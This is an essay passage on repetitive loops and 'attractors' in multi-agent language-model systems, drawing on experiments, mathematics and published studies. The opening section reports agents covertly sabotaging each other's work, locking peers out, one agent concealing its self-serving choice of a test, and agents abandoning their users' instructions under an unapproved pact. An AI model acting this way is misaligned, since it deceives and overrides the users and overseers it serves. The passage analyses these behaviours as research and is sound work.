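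Copies of one model may be especially prone to interfering with each other's work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Each had to name a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 of them chose the same name.

In another of these experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, about 20,500 requests per job. Some jobs got through, so this was not quite a livelock, but the agents would have done better if all of them had asked less often. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules like asking less often, although its success would depend on their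 prompts and on the model's tendency to cooperate.

Two people blocking each other in a corridor can get past as soon as one of them waits, because there is room for both, but waiting doesn't help agents whose goals can't all be met at once.

### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic tested this case with a task based on behaviour it had seen in real use. It started three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held an application's server-side code, written in Python. Each agent had to translate this code into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with every model.

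One of the contests that Anthropic describes involves Go, Rust and TypeScript. If each agent replaces any backend that isn't in its own language, no version will satisfy all three. The first agent would install a Go version, the second would replace it with a Rust version, and the third would replace that with a TypeScript version. The first would then find its work gone.

A loop detector attached to a single agent could easily miss this. The agent repeats its action only after the backend has changed, which is when Yu and colleagues consider a repeated action potentially useful, and the action succeeds each time. A monitor would have to track the backend across all three agents to detect that it keeps returning to the same languages.

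In the actual runs, all the models quickly treated the others' interference as deliberate. They began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own, sometimes covertly, and became more aggressive as the conflict went on.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or did not settle, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

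Agents can end the livelock by shutting the others out or by giving up, much as a message limit ends an exchange of goodbyes. The backend is then left in the language of the agent that was quickest to shut the others out or slowest to give up, and neither trait makes that language a better choice for the owner.

### How some runs reached a truce

The agents made peace when they realised the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs, they left apologies in text files or commit messages. They then removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. An agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

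The 98% for Mythos 5 measures only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed this before the three agreed. Anthropic remarks that the Mythos models often succeeded in shutting the others out before they looked for a better solution, and concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating.

Several groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest, measuring how well the application ran in each language and letting the winner have the codebase. In one case, the Rust agent proposed an objective test. It noted privately that Rust would probably win, and took care not to seem to be choosing the test for that reason. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded.

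This ended the conflict, but two of the agents had stopped following their users' instructions because of an agreement that no user had approved. The requests for a human seem the better outcome, since the agents were not entitled to choose the language. As in the shop, nobody had the authority to decide, but here no agent could have gained that authority by accepting responsibility for the task.

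The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents come into conflict over a codebase, or how those conflicts would end. Anthropic gives no frequency for the real behaviour that inspired the test. The 120 runs per model also repeat one scenario with three copies of the same model, and a mixed group might behave differently. No agent was malfunctioning in the usual sense when the livelock began. Each was pursuing its assigned task, and the conflict would not have arisen if each had been alone on the machine.

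The differences between models still show that the conflict alone doesn't determine the outcome. Anthropic says Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 behaved as they did because they repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do. That fits the runs it describes, but the older models may also have been slower to find out that the others had their own instructions. An experiment could test this by telling all three agents about each other's instructions at the start. If the older models then reached a truce as often as Mythos 5, they had mainly lacked information. If they kept fighting, Anthropic's explanation would be much stronger.

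## What it would take for a loop to be an attractor

Some researchers use the word "attractor" for loops that arise between agents. The term comes from dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies what happens when a rule is applied repeatedly. In that field, repetition alone does not make a loop an attractor.

### Fixed points, cycles and basins

*Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a chapter of lecture notes by the mathematician John Milnor, uses this rule as an example:

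$$f(x) = x^2(3-2x)$$

Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.352, then 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, 0.028 and so on towards 0. Starting from 0.6, the numbers rise towards 1. The rule leaves 0, ½ and 1 unchanged, so all three are fixed points. But starting from 0.49, the numbers move away from ½, and the distance grows by about half at each step. So a system can stay at a fixed point even if it would never reach that point from nearby.

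The basin of a fixed point is the set of starting points that lead to it. Between 0 and 1, the basin of 0 is everything below ½, and the basin of 1 is everything above ½.

Changing the rule from $f(x)$ to $1 - f(x)$ produces a cycle. A start at 0.4 then gives 0.648, 0.284, 0.803, 0.101, 0.972 and 0.002, and the numbers settle into alternating between 0 and 1. For systems that move continuously, the counterpart is a limit cycle, a closed path that neighbouring paths spiral into or out of. In Shocklab's *Limit Cycles*, a point travels round a centre while its distance $r$ from the centre changes at the rate $r(1-r^2)$. The point moves outwards at $r = 0.5$, where the rate is 0.375, and inwards at $r = 2$, where it is −6, approaching the circle $r = 1$ in both cases.

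Milnor's notes set three conditions for an attracting set. The rule must map the set onto itself, every start close enough to the set must end up there, and a start very close to the set must stay close throughout. The last condition rules out a point on a circle that every start eventually reaches, if a slight push off the point can send the system all the way round before it returns. In *Loeng 9*, lecture slides for a university course, Kartofelev adds that an attractor must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the other conditions. Without this requirement, the whole interval from 0 to 1 would count as an attractor of Milnor's rule, and "the agents keep writing English" might count as an attractor of almost any conversation.

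Milnor found that evolutionary biologists objected strongly to the word "attractor" because to them it implied a force that steers evolution. He replies in a footnote that the word only describes where typical runs go. Calling an exchange of goodbyes an attractor therefore doesn't explain why so many runs end up there. The explanation has to come from something about the models, and self-reinforcement is one candidate.

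### Why a transcript doesn't fit the definitions

The update rule only adds to the transcript, so the transcript is longer after 30 goodbyes than after 29. The full state therefore never recurs, and strictly speaking the conversation has no fixed points or cycles.

In principle, a limit on how much text a model can read solves this problem. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat every text that fits into a model's context window as one state. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out whenever the model writes a new one, so states can recur. Their toy model has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens, which makes 14 possible states. But two agents exchanging 20-token goodbyes would need 5,000 messages to fill a 100,000-token window, and most runs end long before that.

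Random sampling is a bigger difficulty, because an agent that has written ten goodbyes can still write something else, whereas a number that has reached 0 under Milnor's rule stays there. Zekri and colleagues prove that, once the window is full, the states their system keeps revisiting form a single connected group. In the long run, the system visits each state with a frequency that doesn't depend on the prompt. By this standard, no loop lasts forever, and two different loops can't have permanently separate basins.

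The long run can take a very long time to reach, though. The toy model has only 14 states. At a temperature of 2, its state stopped depending on where it had started after about 30 steps, and at a temperature of 1, after about 300. At 0.2, it still depended on the starting state after a million steps. A pair of agents could stay in one pattern for longer than anyone would pay to run them, even though the theorem implies that they will eventually leave it.

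Ruelle (1981) proposed a different definition for attractors observed under small random disturbances, in *Small Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems and the Definition of Attractors*. Sampling from a language model isn't always a small disturbance, because one unlikely word can change the subject.

Whether a loop is an attractor also depends on which summary of the transcript a researcher tracks. Suppose a leader and a worker keep thanking each other in new words. If the summary is the exact wording, nothing repeats. If it is the topic, the conversation has reached a fixed point, and if it also includes who is speaking, the conversation is in a cycle of two states. A summary can also leave out information that affects what happens next. For example, the chance of another thank-you may depend on how many came before, but a summary might record only whether the latest message is one.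 *Metastable Markov chains* (Landim, 2018) describes the general problem that predicting the next value of a simplified process may require more than its present value. Researchers should therefore choose the summary before they look at the results, and it should relate to progress on the task.

### Sets that a run never leaves, or rarely leaves

A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Absorbing states and absorbing sets in such a chain are closer counterparts to an attractor. *Maintaining Informative Coherence* (2024) defines an absorbing state as one that the chain never leaves once it arrives. An absorbing set is a group of states that the chain can enter but not leave.

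*The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) treats the symbol that ends a text as an absorbing state, one that nothing can lead out of. For two agents, the equivalent is the end of the conversation. An exchange of goodbyes is not absorbing as long as either agent might still end the run or change the subject. It becomes absorbing if the agents can no longer leave it, as when agents with short histories repeat themselves exactly at a temperature of zero.

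A metastable set is one that the chain eventually leaves, but only after staying much longer than it took to settle in. Landim's example is a random walk through four large cubes arranged in a ring, each touching its neighbours at a single point. If each cube is 100 points wide, the walk takes on the order of 10,000 steps for its position to no longer depend much on where in the cube it started, and on the order of a million steps to leave the cube. By contrast, three lines of 100 points that meet at one end are not metastable, because settling within a line and reaching the junction both take on the order of 10,000 steps.

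This gives a criterion that can apply to agents. An exchange of thanks is metastable if two agents fall into it within four messages and stay there for 400, but not if they take ten messages to get there and leave after twelve more. There is no sharp boundary between these cases. *Metastability and small eigenvalues in Markov chains* calls the concept "rather flexible", since a system may have metastable states on several timescales.

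### An illustrative model of leaving a loop

How long a loop lasts depends on the chance of leaving it, and especially on whether that chance changes as the loop goes on. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers. Two agents in a loop each take one turn per round. Either can end the loop, independently of the other.

If each agent does so with probability 0.1, the loop survives a round with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. It survives 20 rounds with probability

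$$0.81^{20} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5%. On average it ends after about five rounds.

Now let each agent's exit probability shrink by a fifth every round, so that it is 0.1, then 0.08, then 0.064. In round $n$ it is $p_n = 0.1 \times 0.8^{\,n-1}$. The loop never ends if both agents fail to leave in every round, which has the probability

$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-p_n)^2$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p - p^2/2$. The exit probabilities add up to $0.1/(1-0.8) = 0.5$, and half their squares add up to $0.005/(1-0.64) \approx 0.014$. For two agents, the logarithm is therefore about $-2 \times 0.514 = -1.03$, and

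$$e^{-1.03} \approx 0.36$$

So about 36% of these loops never end, although in every single round each agent had some chance of ending them.

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give the general condition for a model that writes one text in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*. If no step is certain to end the text, the text is sure to end if and only if its exit probabilities over all steps add up to infinity. Each agent's probabilities above add up to only 0.5. If each agent's exit probability is instead 0.1 divided by the round number, the sum is infinite and every loop ends, but possibly very late.

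| Loops still running after | Exit probability stays at 0.1 | Shrinks by a fifth each round | 0.1 divided by the round number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 34.9% | 49.7% | 62.4% |
| 20 rounds | 1.5% | 36.1% | 47.9% |
| 1,000 rounds | practically none | 35.7% | 22.0% |
| 1,000,000 rounds | practically none | 35.7% | 5.5% |

At round 20, loops that are certain to end outnumber loops that may last forever. An experiment that stops there can show that leaving a loop has become difficult, but not that it is impossible.

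For real models, "never" is probably too strong. Du and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, always finishes its text. Its internal values stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes, so the probability of the end symbol can't fall below some positive level. In a conversation, that symbol ends only the message, and the framework then calls the other agent. But the same reasoning gives an agreed end word a minimum probability, unless the program samples only from the most probable tokens and so excludes it. Xu and colleagues' repeated sentences also stopped gaining probability after a while, which fits an exit probability that levels off above zero. If it levels off at 1 in 10,000 per message, every loop eventually ends, but a loop that has reached this level lasts another 5,000 rounds of two messages on average.

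### Failing to stop and getting stuck

The model distinguishes two problems that look the same in a transcript. If the framework offers no way out, the exit probability is zero from the first goodbye, whatever the agents would prefer. All loops then survive 20 rounds, but their length has no effect on what the agents would do if they could leave. If the agents do have an exit and each uses it with probability 0.1 per round, 19% of the remaining loops end every round, so a loop that has lasted 20 rounds is no harder to leave than a new one.

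With self-reinforcement, the agents can still leave the loop but become less likely to do so as it continues. In the version where the chance of leaving shrinks, 19% of loops end in the first round, but only 0.3% of those that reach the twentieth round end there. About 99% of the loops that continue past the twentieth round never end. An interruption after three rounds can therefore help more than the same interruption after twenty.

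Older loops can end less often than newer ones even if each loop's chance of ending stays constant, so this pattern alone doesn't show self-reinforcement. Suppose half of all loops have a 50% chance of ending in each round and the other half have a 2% chance. In the first round, 26% of the loops end. By the sixth, nearly all the loops with the 50% chance are gone, and only 3.6% of the remaining loops end in that round.

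A researcher can avoid this problem by setting the length of the loop, much as Xu and colleagues pasted in repeated sentences. The researcher would take a single conversation, add two, ten or twenty goodbyes to different copies, and measure how often the agents leave the loop in the next round. If they leave least often in the copies with twenty goodbyes, the added repetition is responsible, because the copies are otherwise identical.

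### Five tests and what each explanation predicts

Five further experiments can help distinguish between a fault in each agent, an interaction between the agents, and a missing stop rule. The table gives the predictions of each explanation on its own. Ko and Geiping varied the topics and partners in their debates, which corresponds to two of these tests. They use the term "attractor-like basins" by analogy with dynamical systems.

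| Test | Fault in each agent | Interaction between agents | Missing stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from varied openings | The agent loops wherever its fault is triggered, even without a partner | Many openings lead the pair to the same loop | Repetition starts when the work runs out, whatever the opening |
| Disturb the loop | It returns if the trigger is still in the transcript | It returns after a small disturbance, even with work left to do | The agents do any new work, then resume |
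| Replace one partner | The faulty agent still loops, unless the new partner ends the run | Some pairings loop more or less than the two models' separate records imply | Every pairing continues past the end of the task |
| Replace a partner with a fixed script | The agent still loops | The loop weakens, because the script doesn't react | The agent replies for as long as the program calls it |
| Give the agents a working way to stop | The agent doesn't use it | The agent uses it when tested alone, but seldom with its partner | The agents use it soon after the task ends |

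Starting the agents from **varied openings** gives an estimate of the loop's basin, the set of openings that lead to it. Milnor's 1985 definition of an attractor requires only a positive chance that a randomly chosen start will lead there, so not every opening has to end in the loop. The estimate depends on how the openings are chosen, and 200 requests for trading software would cover only a small part of what agents talk about. The test is also weak evidence about causes, since each of the three explanations allows loops from many openings. The point at which repetition begins is the most useful evidence. If agents start thanking each other while half the task is undone, a missing stop rule can't be the whole explanation.

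An experimenter can disturb a loop by copying the conversation and replacing the latest goodbye in one copy with something else, such as a question about an unfinished part of the task, while the other copy continues unchanged. If the disturbed pair answers the question, finishes the work and only then says goodbye again, the loop came back because the agents had nothing left to do. If they drop the question after one reply and return to their goodbyes, the loop resembles an attractor. If they wander through several new topics before returning, the loop is more like the point on the circle, which everything reaches but which isn't stable.

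However, the earlier goodbyes are still in the transcript and may draw the agents back into the loop. Another copy should therefore keep the same question but leave out those goodbyes. If only the pair with the earlier goodbyes returns to the loop, the repeated text is sustaining it.

**A different partner.** It seems natural to conclude that a loop which disappears with a new partner must have come from the interaction. But either agent can end a conversation, so a partner that readily says "stop" will end loops with anyone. The exit model shows what to expect if the agents don't influence each other. Let $S_{AA}$ be the share of loops that survive 20 rounds between two copies of model A, and $S_{BB}$ the share for model B. Without any influence, the mixed pair should have

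$$S_{AB} = \sqrt{S_{AA} \times S_{BB}}$$

because each model contributes its own chance of staying. If 64% of loops survive with two copies of A and 4% with two copies of B, the prediction for the mixed pair is 16%. A result of 50% would suggest that A keeps B in the loop, and a result of 2% that B gets A out of it by more than simply leaving. The comparison needs the same topics and roles for all three pairings, and it treats loops of one kind as equally hard to leave. If some topics make every model more likely to stay, the formula can fail without any influence between the agents.

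A new partner also changes the rule that drives the conversation, while a disturbance changes only the conversation's current state. According to Milnor's notes, a small enough change in the rule can make an attracting set much smaller but can't make it disappear. With language models it is hard to tell which changes are small, because one added word in a role prompt may change every reply. It makes sense to start with a slightly different version of the same model and then try a model from another company.

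To test whether a loop depends on the partner's reactions, one should record the partner's messages from a real loop and play them back to a fresh copy of the agent as a fixed script, whatever the agent replies. A script that just sends "Thank you, goodbye" twenty times is a poor test because the script supplies the repetition. If the agent loops as often with the recorded messages as it did with the live partner, the loop doesn't depend on the partner's reactions, though it may still depend on the partner's words. A script of varied, useful messages can check this. If the agent repeats itself even then, it has a fault of its own.

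Both agents need a command that ends the conversation immediately, and role prompts that allow them to use it even if the task is unfinished. CAMEL provided an end token without giving agents that permission.

The experimenter should also vary when the exit command becomes available. If the agents kept looping only because they had no exit, they should use the command as readily after ten rounds of goodbyes as at the start. In the model with shrinking probabilities, 36% of loops never end when both agents have the command from the start. That rises to 90% if the command arrives after ten rounds and the agents' readiness to leave has been shrinking in the meantime.

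## Experiments on long conversations between models

The simplest system in which to look for an attractor is a single model that repeatedly rewrites its own last answer. If even this system settles into a pattern, two models that answer each other might too.

### Rewriting the same sentence

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then to paraphrase the paraphrases, for 15 rounds. One sentence was about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. GPT-4o-mini wrote in round seven that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" and in round eight that it "acts as a protection". In round nine the model called it a safeguard again, in almost the same sentence as in round seven.

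To measure this, the researchers compared each version $T_i$ with the one from two rounds earlier. Let $d$ be the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to run from 0 to 1. For $M$ versions, the score is

$$\tau = 1 - \text{average of } d(T_i, T_{i-2}) \text{ for } i = 3, \dots, M$$

A score of 1 means that every version exactly matches the one from two rounds earlier. Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A model that stopped changing the text would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't establish a cycle. Versions from even rounds resembled each other, as did those from odd rounds, but the two groups differed, which is better evidence of a cycle.

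If one sentence is a good paraphrase of another, the reverse is also true, so a model instructed only to change a text can change it back. Wang and colleagues also showed the model both the previous and the current versions and required a text that differed from both. The cycle then had three steps. In both set-ups, the model returned to an old text about as soon as the instructions allowed.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to self-reinforcement. This effect must differ somewhat from the one Xu and colleagues measured, because their model could see the repeated sentences and copy them, whereas in the basic paraphrasing experiment the model sees only the latest version. Over the rounds, the model gave a higher probability to its next version, and also to getting back from that version to the one before. It seems to drift towards pairs of sentences that it is likely to paraphrase into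 each other.

The cycle persisted when the program picked one of four prompts at random each round, and when four different models took turns. It also persisted when the researchers edited 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms reduced the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words reduced it to 0.62. Because the researchers edited every round, these results don't show how quickly the cycle recovers from a single disturbance. The program probably strengthened the cycle by generating ten paraphrases each round and keeping the most probable one. The cycle weakened when the program kept a random one instead.

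Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, also fed a model's output back to it, but tracked meaning instead of wording. A separate program turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. With a paraphrasing prompt, the texts settled into one cluster and did not alternate. This is compatible with the two-step cycles, because replacing "safeguard" with "protection" hardly changes a text's meaning.

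When the prompt asked the model to negate its last answer, no lasting cluster formed. Neither prompt produced a cycle, a category Tacheny had defined, although negation might be expected to make the model alternate between a statement and its opposite. Whether a run counts as settled depends on thresholds for how similar successive texts are and how close they all stay to a common centre, with a few exceptions allowed. Tacheny concludes that the prompt controls whether a loop settles, since the model was the same in both cases. Two prompts are limited evidence for a general rule, but they show that an instruction can prevent settling in a model that would otherwise settle.

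### Two models with no instructions

Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup*, connected two base models, Mistral Nemo Base 2407 (12 billion parameters) and Llama 2 13B (13 billion), and gave them no roles, task or instructions. Base models have learned to continue text but have had no further training as chat assistants.

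Each run started from one of 50 sentences, ten each from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and a list written by GPT-4o. Mistral continued the sentence with up to 50 tokens, Llama continued Mistral's text, and they alternated until each had written 25 times. Each model read only the other's latest message.

The researchers read the transcripts and found that 35 of the 50 runs fell into repetition. Some runs began to repeat early and others only in the last few turns, so some of the remaining 15 might have done so if they had continued. Several of those 15 wandered off their subject, and some suddenly produced computer code or lists of numbers. With only 50 runs, the true rate of repetition for openings like these could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

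Maiti and colleagues also looked for the onset with four measures, each comparing consecutive messages: the distance between their embeddings, the share of words in common, the overlap in short phrases, and the change in how well one message followed from the last. A program flagged a run when the difference stayed below a cutoff for three steps in a row. The embeddings gave the clearest signal. But they chose the cutoffs by comparison with their own labels, so the program doesn't independently confirm the 35.

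One published example started with something odd about train stations at night and moved on to coffee shops. One model then wrote, "I like to go to the local grocery store," and in the same message repeated the sentence for the pharmacy, the post office, the library and the bank. This looks like the crater sentence that Xu and colleagues' model kept repeating on its own, except that here a second model received the text and continued it.

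The study has no runs in which either model talks to a copy of itself or continues its own text, so one can't tell whether the pair looped more than Mistral or Llama would have alone. The result is also hard to apply to agents built on chat models, which are trained to answer a message rather than continue it.

### Debates on twenty topics

Ko and Geiping had chat models debate 20 topics, including the death penalty, school uniforms and Pokémon GO. In each debate, they instructed one agent that it believed a statement in favour and the other that it believed a statement against. After a neutral opening message, the agents debated for 20 turns. Both agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed-play. Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in self-play, for ten turns, because of the cost.

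The researchers converted every message into an embedding $e_i$ of 384 numbers. Messages about zoos resemble each other whoever writes them, so the researchers subtracted the average embedding for the topic:

$$x_i = e_i - \text{average of all } e_j \text{ on the same topic}$$

The remainder reflects the model, its role and the course of the conversation. The researchers then took the last message of each debate as its endpoint and asked whether a model's endpoints on different topics were close to each other and separate from those of other models.

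For model $A$, let $W(A)$ be the average squared distance between its self-play endpoints and their centre $\mu_A$. Let $d^2(A,B)$ be the average squared distance between an endpoint of $A$ and an endpoint of $B$. The basin separation score compares the closest other model with $A$'s own spread:

$$S(A) = \min_{B \neq A} \frac{d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

The scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping read values above one as a sign that each model has its own region. But no model could have scored below one, because the average squared distance between two sets of points always splits into three parts:

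$$d^2(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

Dividing by $W(A)$ gives a score of at least 1. Two models whose endpoints were spread the same way around the same centre would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

Two models can score below 2 and still tend to end up in different places, as Nemotron and its closest neighbour, Gemini Flash, do. Based on the published spreads, their centres are about 0.34 apart. Nemotron's endpoints are typically about 0.61 from their own centre, while Gemini Flash's are tightly bunched. Gemini Flash's endpoints are therefore closer, on average, to Nemotron's centre than Nemotron's own endpoints are.

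A silhouette score is a better test of whether the regions are distinct. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when points are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. In a two-dimensional projection, the endpoints scored 0.066 when grouped by model and −0.032 when grouped by topic. Fewer than one in a thousand random groupings scored as high as the grouping by model, so the model does affect how a debate ends, but only slightly.

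An attractor should also make conversations with different starts more similar over time. Ko and Geiping compared how widely each model's messages were spread across topics in the first and last turns. The third column below shows the ratio of the last turn's spread to the first's, and values under 1 mean that the messages moved closer together. The last column measures the partner's influence and is explained later.

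| Model | Separation score | Last-turn spread relative to first | Pull towards partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.357 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 | 0.266 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.442 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 2.59 | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.665 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.517 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.588 |

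Debates grew more similar as they went on for three models, Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, and the word "attractor" fits their data reasonably well. For each of the other five, the debates became more varied but still ended in a characteristic area. The researchers therefore describe the regions as broad and don't claim that a model's debates end at a single point.

Two checks support the idea that these regions come from the models. In the first, both agents were neutral discussants, and the debates still separated by model. In the second, the researchers repeated some of the self-play debates with three random seeds, and the runs ended in similar regions. The broad pattern also held when they redid the analysis with a different embedding program.

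### How much a partner changes the ending

For mixed-play, Ko and Geiping first asked whether two models end up closer together after debating each other than after debating themselves. Let $s_A$ be the endpoint of model $A$ in self-play on some topic, and $m_{A|B}$ its endpoint on the same topic when its partner is $B$. Pair contraction is

$$C_{AB} = 1 - \frac{\lVert m_{A|B} - m_{B|A} \rVert}{\lVert s_A - s_B \rVert}$$

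If the self-play endpoints are 10 units apart and the mixed-play endpoints 7, the contraction is 30%.

The average contraction was 23.6% over 17 pairings, one of which repeats Grok and Qwen in the opposite order. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano had the largest contraction, 68.0%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved slightly apart, at −1.3%. In 13 of the 17 pairings, the contraction was too large to be a likely result of the choice of topics. The 23.6% average depends on comparing debates on the same topic. When the researchers first averaged each model's endpoints over all topics, the figure was 44.0%.

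Some contraction will occur in any conversation where the speakers answer each other. Two models that have just discussed the cost of school uniforms for poor families will both mention cost and poor families, whereas their separate self-play debates may have ended on different points. The contraction shows that partners affect each other's final messages, but it doesn't establish that one model's attractor pulls on another.

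To find out which model moved, the researchers drew a line from $s_A$ to $s_B$ and measured how far along it $A$'s mixed-play endpoint lay. This is the partnerward pull:

$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B} - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means the partner made no difference in that direction, and 1 means $A$ moved all the way to where $B$ ends up by itself. If the line is 10 units long and $A$ moves 3 units along it and 4 units sideways, the pull is 0.3 and the sideways drift is 0.4.

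Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.665. Ko and Geiping conclude that Claude Haiku resists its partners and that GPT-4.1 nano is easily moved. But GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one of the 17 pairings, with GPT-4o mini, also from OpenAI, so its average may reflect that pair as much as GPT-4.1 nano in general.

Chance also inflates the average pull, but not the average contraction. Suppose that two models behave identically and ignore their partners, so that every endpoint is a random draw from the same cloud of points. If $A$'s self-play endpoint happens to be near the edge of the cloud, its next endpoint will probably be nearer the middle, where $B$'s endpoint is also likely to be. This counts as movement towards the partner. The average pull in this example is about 0.5, while the average contraction is about zero. For models with different centres,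 the pull due to chance is smaller but still positive. Replacing the mixed-play debate on each topic with a second self-play debate would show its size. The researchers made a similar correction for the sideways drift, where chance accounted for 0.752 of an average 0.817, but they report the pull uncorrected.

The agents' influence on each other was clearest in what they wrote. A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored every message from 0 to 1 on traits such as flattery and meta-commentary (remarks about the conversation). When talking to itself, Claude Haiku averaged 0.331 for meta-commentary, the highest score, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.116. Claude Haiku's partners averaged 0.151 higher on this trait than they did when talking to themselves. In a debate about banning mobile phones in schools, Claude Haiku asked whether the two agents had really tested their agreement. Gemini Flash Lite praised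 this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and soon began making similar remarks.

### When a shared style becomes a loop

Two agents can share a style, such as commenting on their conversation, and still make new points. Grok's debates ended in an area typical of Grok, yet its consecutive messages shared little wording. Ko and Geiping measured the overlap with ROUGE-L, which scores two texts from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words they share. For Grok and Claude, the score rose from about 0.13 to 0.2 over a debate. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, it levelled off between 0.67 and 0.85, meaning that much of each message had already appeared in the previous one.

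Some of these debates were clearly loops. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite began by discussing school uniforms. Gemini complimented its partner and GPT-4o mini thanked it. By the later turns, Gemini was calling its partner's dedication "truly inspiring", GPT-4o mini was calling Gemini's commitment inspiring, and neither model was making new arguments about uniforms. Nemotron, debating violent video games with itself, repeated slogans word for word. The study gives examples of such runs but doesn't count them, so it can't show whether loops are more common in some regions than in others.

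Across all the debates, the agents' average agreement score rose gradually from 0.279 in the opening turns to 0.688 at the end, while their average rebuttal score fell from 0.157 to 0.061. This left them with less to discuss, but they could not end the debate before turn 20.

The researchers varied only the starting conditions and didn't disturb any debate while it was under way, so the experiment doesn't show whether a debate would return to the same area after being disturbed. A single final message also can't show that a debate had settled, because a debate that was still changing at turn 20 could have produced the same message. The debates were still moving further from their original topics at the end.

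### Claude's conversations with itself

The best-known example of a conversational attractor comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on the model's testing. Its chapter on the model's welfare discusses conversations between copies of the model, partly under the heading "The 'spiritual bliss' attractor state".

Two copies of a model talked to each other without a task. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of such conversations moved from philosophical questions to mutual thanks, then to a last phase of symbols and very few words. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a post about possible explanations, puts the share at about 100% and gives an example of the last phase. One copy writes a long farewell about consciousness and silence that ends with "Namaste". The other says "Namaste" back and describes a perfect stillness, and the first answers with a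 folded-hands emoji and the word "Silence".

The state also appeared in automated tests that gave models specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. According to a system card passage quoted in a reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, about 13% of these conversations reached the state within 50 turns, and Anthropic had seen no other comparable state. If the tasks were still unfinished at that point, a missing stop rule can't fully explain the state.

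Jake Eaton, interviewing the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described the state as "some sort of feedback loop". Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it to passing a picture through an image generator again and again, which usually produces a grotesque caricature. In Ko and Geiping's summary of the explanation for Claude, each copy reflects its partner's positive tendencies back slightly stronger, and the small increases compound.

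The arithmetic is the same as for interest on a loan. If each message is 5% warmer than the one before, the fiftieth is

$$1.05^{49} \approx 10.9$$

times as warm as the first. A person reading any two neighbouring messages would hardly notice the difference. The explanation also predicts that the warmth should stop growing with a partner that doesn't return it, which an experimenter could test with a fixed script.

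However, repeated exchange doesn't strengthen every tendency. When Ko and Geiping let copies of a model discuss a topic without assigned sides, each model's stated opinion settled at a level typical of that model rather than becoming steadily more extreme. Flattery increased between the first and last three turns for GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5, but decreased for Claude Haiku, Grok 4.1 and Nemotron. Amplification alone therefore doesn't explain why this model amplifies gratitude and spirituality in particular.

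Growing enthusiasm fits the middle of Claude's conversations better than the end. It should produce longer and more excited messages, but the messages shrank to a few words and symbols. This last phase may have occurred because the copies of Claude had no way to end the conversation, and sending a single emoji was about as close as they could get.

*Section 5*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a reduction in spiritual behaviour compared with earlier Claude models. That result comes from an automated behavioural audit, so it doesn't establish what two copies of the model would do if left to talk to each other.

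### Other models with nothing to do

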